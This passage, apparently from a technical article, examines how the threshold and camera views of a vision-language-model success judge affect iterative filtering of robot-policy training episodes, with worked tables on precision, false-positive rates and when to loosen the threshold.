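With the tray and front camera, the 8B judge had an AUROC of 0.485, meaning it scored a cube lying behind the tray higher than a real success slightly more than half the time. No threshold can reliably separate scores that overlap this much. Training with the stricter threshold still did better in that setting, but the reason is unclear because there were only five runs and their results varied widely.

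In other cases, a strict threshold could do harm over several rounds. Suppose a policy succeeds in 40% of its attempts, hovers with the block above the bowl in 10%, and fails in obvious ways in the other 50%. The loose threshold accepts 90% of successes, 80% of hovers and 20% of obvious failures. The strict threshold accepts 50% of successes, 60% of hovers and no obvious failures. It accepts a larger share of hovers than of successes because the hovers happen to give the camera an unusually clear view of the block above the bowl.

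| Success rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 40% | 67% | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| Strict threshold | 40% | 77% | 74% | 70% | 66% |

The strict threshold has the lower false-positive rate and gives the better policy after one round. Its advantage then shrinks because it accepts hovers more often than successes, which raises the ratio of hovers to successes by a fifth each round. The loose threshold accepts more failures at first, but it accepts successes more often than either type of failure. These figures assume exact copying and fixed acceptance rates, as in the earlier calculations for types of failure.

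Before raising the judge's threshold, a team should compare recall with the acceptance rate of each common type of failure. This comparison determines the long-run result, and it can get worse even as the overall false-positive rate falls.

### Adding information instead

In experiments by Guan and colleagues, adding a second camera worked more consistently than using a stricter threshold. The judge checked the second view only if it had accepted the first, and an attempt counted as a success only if it passed both. With the second camera, final success rates ranged from 93.8% to 97.4% across the eight settings. The rate was 93.8% in the setting where the strict threshold had cut success to 72.8%.

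Requiring two acceptances also lowers both r and f, but it can lower f much more than r. If each view has r = 0.95 and f = 0.3 and their mistakes are independent, the combined recall is 0.90 and the combined false-positive rate is 0.09. If both views wrongly accept the same failures, f stays near 0.3. The team chose the second view because it rejected the troublesome failure while accepting at least 75% of successes in the test images.

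Checking a second view requires another camera and up to twice as many judgments. Guan and colleagues gave all the methods the same number of attempts without counting the extra views, so their comparison doesn't show which method is best when the number of views is fixed. The second view was also easy to produce in simulation, but on a real robot, another object or the arm itself may block it.

### Setting a target

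One demanding target is a false-positive rate of at most 2% with a recall of at least 90%. For a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, this gives a precision of 92%, and each kept success takes at most 5.6 attempts on average. With the same judge, precision would be 98% if the policy succeeded half the time, but only 70% if it succeeded 5% of the time.

The measured judges fall well short of this target, including GPT-5 on real recordings and Guo and colleagues' stricter rule. Scripts for tasks with one fixed end position may meet it, since Mirchandani and colleagues' color rules made almost no mistakes.

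Confirming that a judge meets the target also takes more labels than these tests used. If the judge rejects every failure in a hand-labeled sample, the sample needs at least 149 failures to rule out an f above 2% with 95% confidence. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time would need about 186 attempts to produce that many. If the judge accepts one failure, the sample needs about 240 failures. The failures should come from the policy that the judge will filter and include enough examples of each common type of failure.

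### Moving the threshold as the policy improves

Loosening a threshold admits a batch of episodes that the judge had previously rejected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of these extra episodes are successes, not on the precision of the whole accepted set. If loosening raises recall by Δr and the false-positive rate by Δf, then

precision of the extra episodes = pΔr / (pΔr + (1 − p)Δf)

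In the hand-labeled sample from Guo and colleagues, moving from the 0.8 threshold to the plain yes-or-no rule would accept five more of the 22 successes and six more of the 18 failures, so Δr is 0.23 and Δf is 0.33. The next table applies these values to π0.5's success rate on the drawing task before practice, and to its average success rate before practice, after one round and after two.

| Policy's success rate | Precision of episodes above 0.8 | Precision of the extra episodes |
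|---|---|---|
| 22% | 54% | 16% |
| 46% | 78% | 37% |
| 74% | 92% | 66% |
| 87% | 96% | 82% |

The same batch of rejected episodes is mostly failures when the policy is weak and mostly successes once it is strong. If a team will accept one extra failure in return for at least k extra successes, it should loosen the threshold when

pΔr > k(1 − p)Δf

With k = 3 and these rates, loosening the judge becomes worthwhile once the policy succeeds more than about 81% of the time. The right value of k depends on how much good data the team already has. A team with thousands of varied successes gains little from more and can stay strict, while a team with 50 may tolerate more failures. Extra episodes are worth more from a starting position with few examples than from an easy one.

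So a filtering loop should usually start strict and loosen as the policy improves, provided that the error rates stay the same. They can change, as they did in the tray experiment by Guan and colleagues. Training on correct labels multiplied the odds of success by 16, while the judge's acceptance rate for hovers rose by a factor of only 1.6. As far as contamination was concerned, the threshold could therefore have been looser.

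A stricter threshold would probably have discarded many good attempts along with the remaining hovers, because the tray's rim hid more than half of those hovers from the front camera, making them look like successes. At that stage, changing the camera would help more than changing the threshold. A team can find this out only by labeling a fresh sample of the improved policy's failures.
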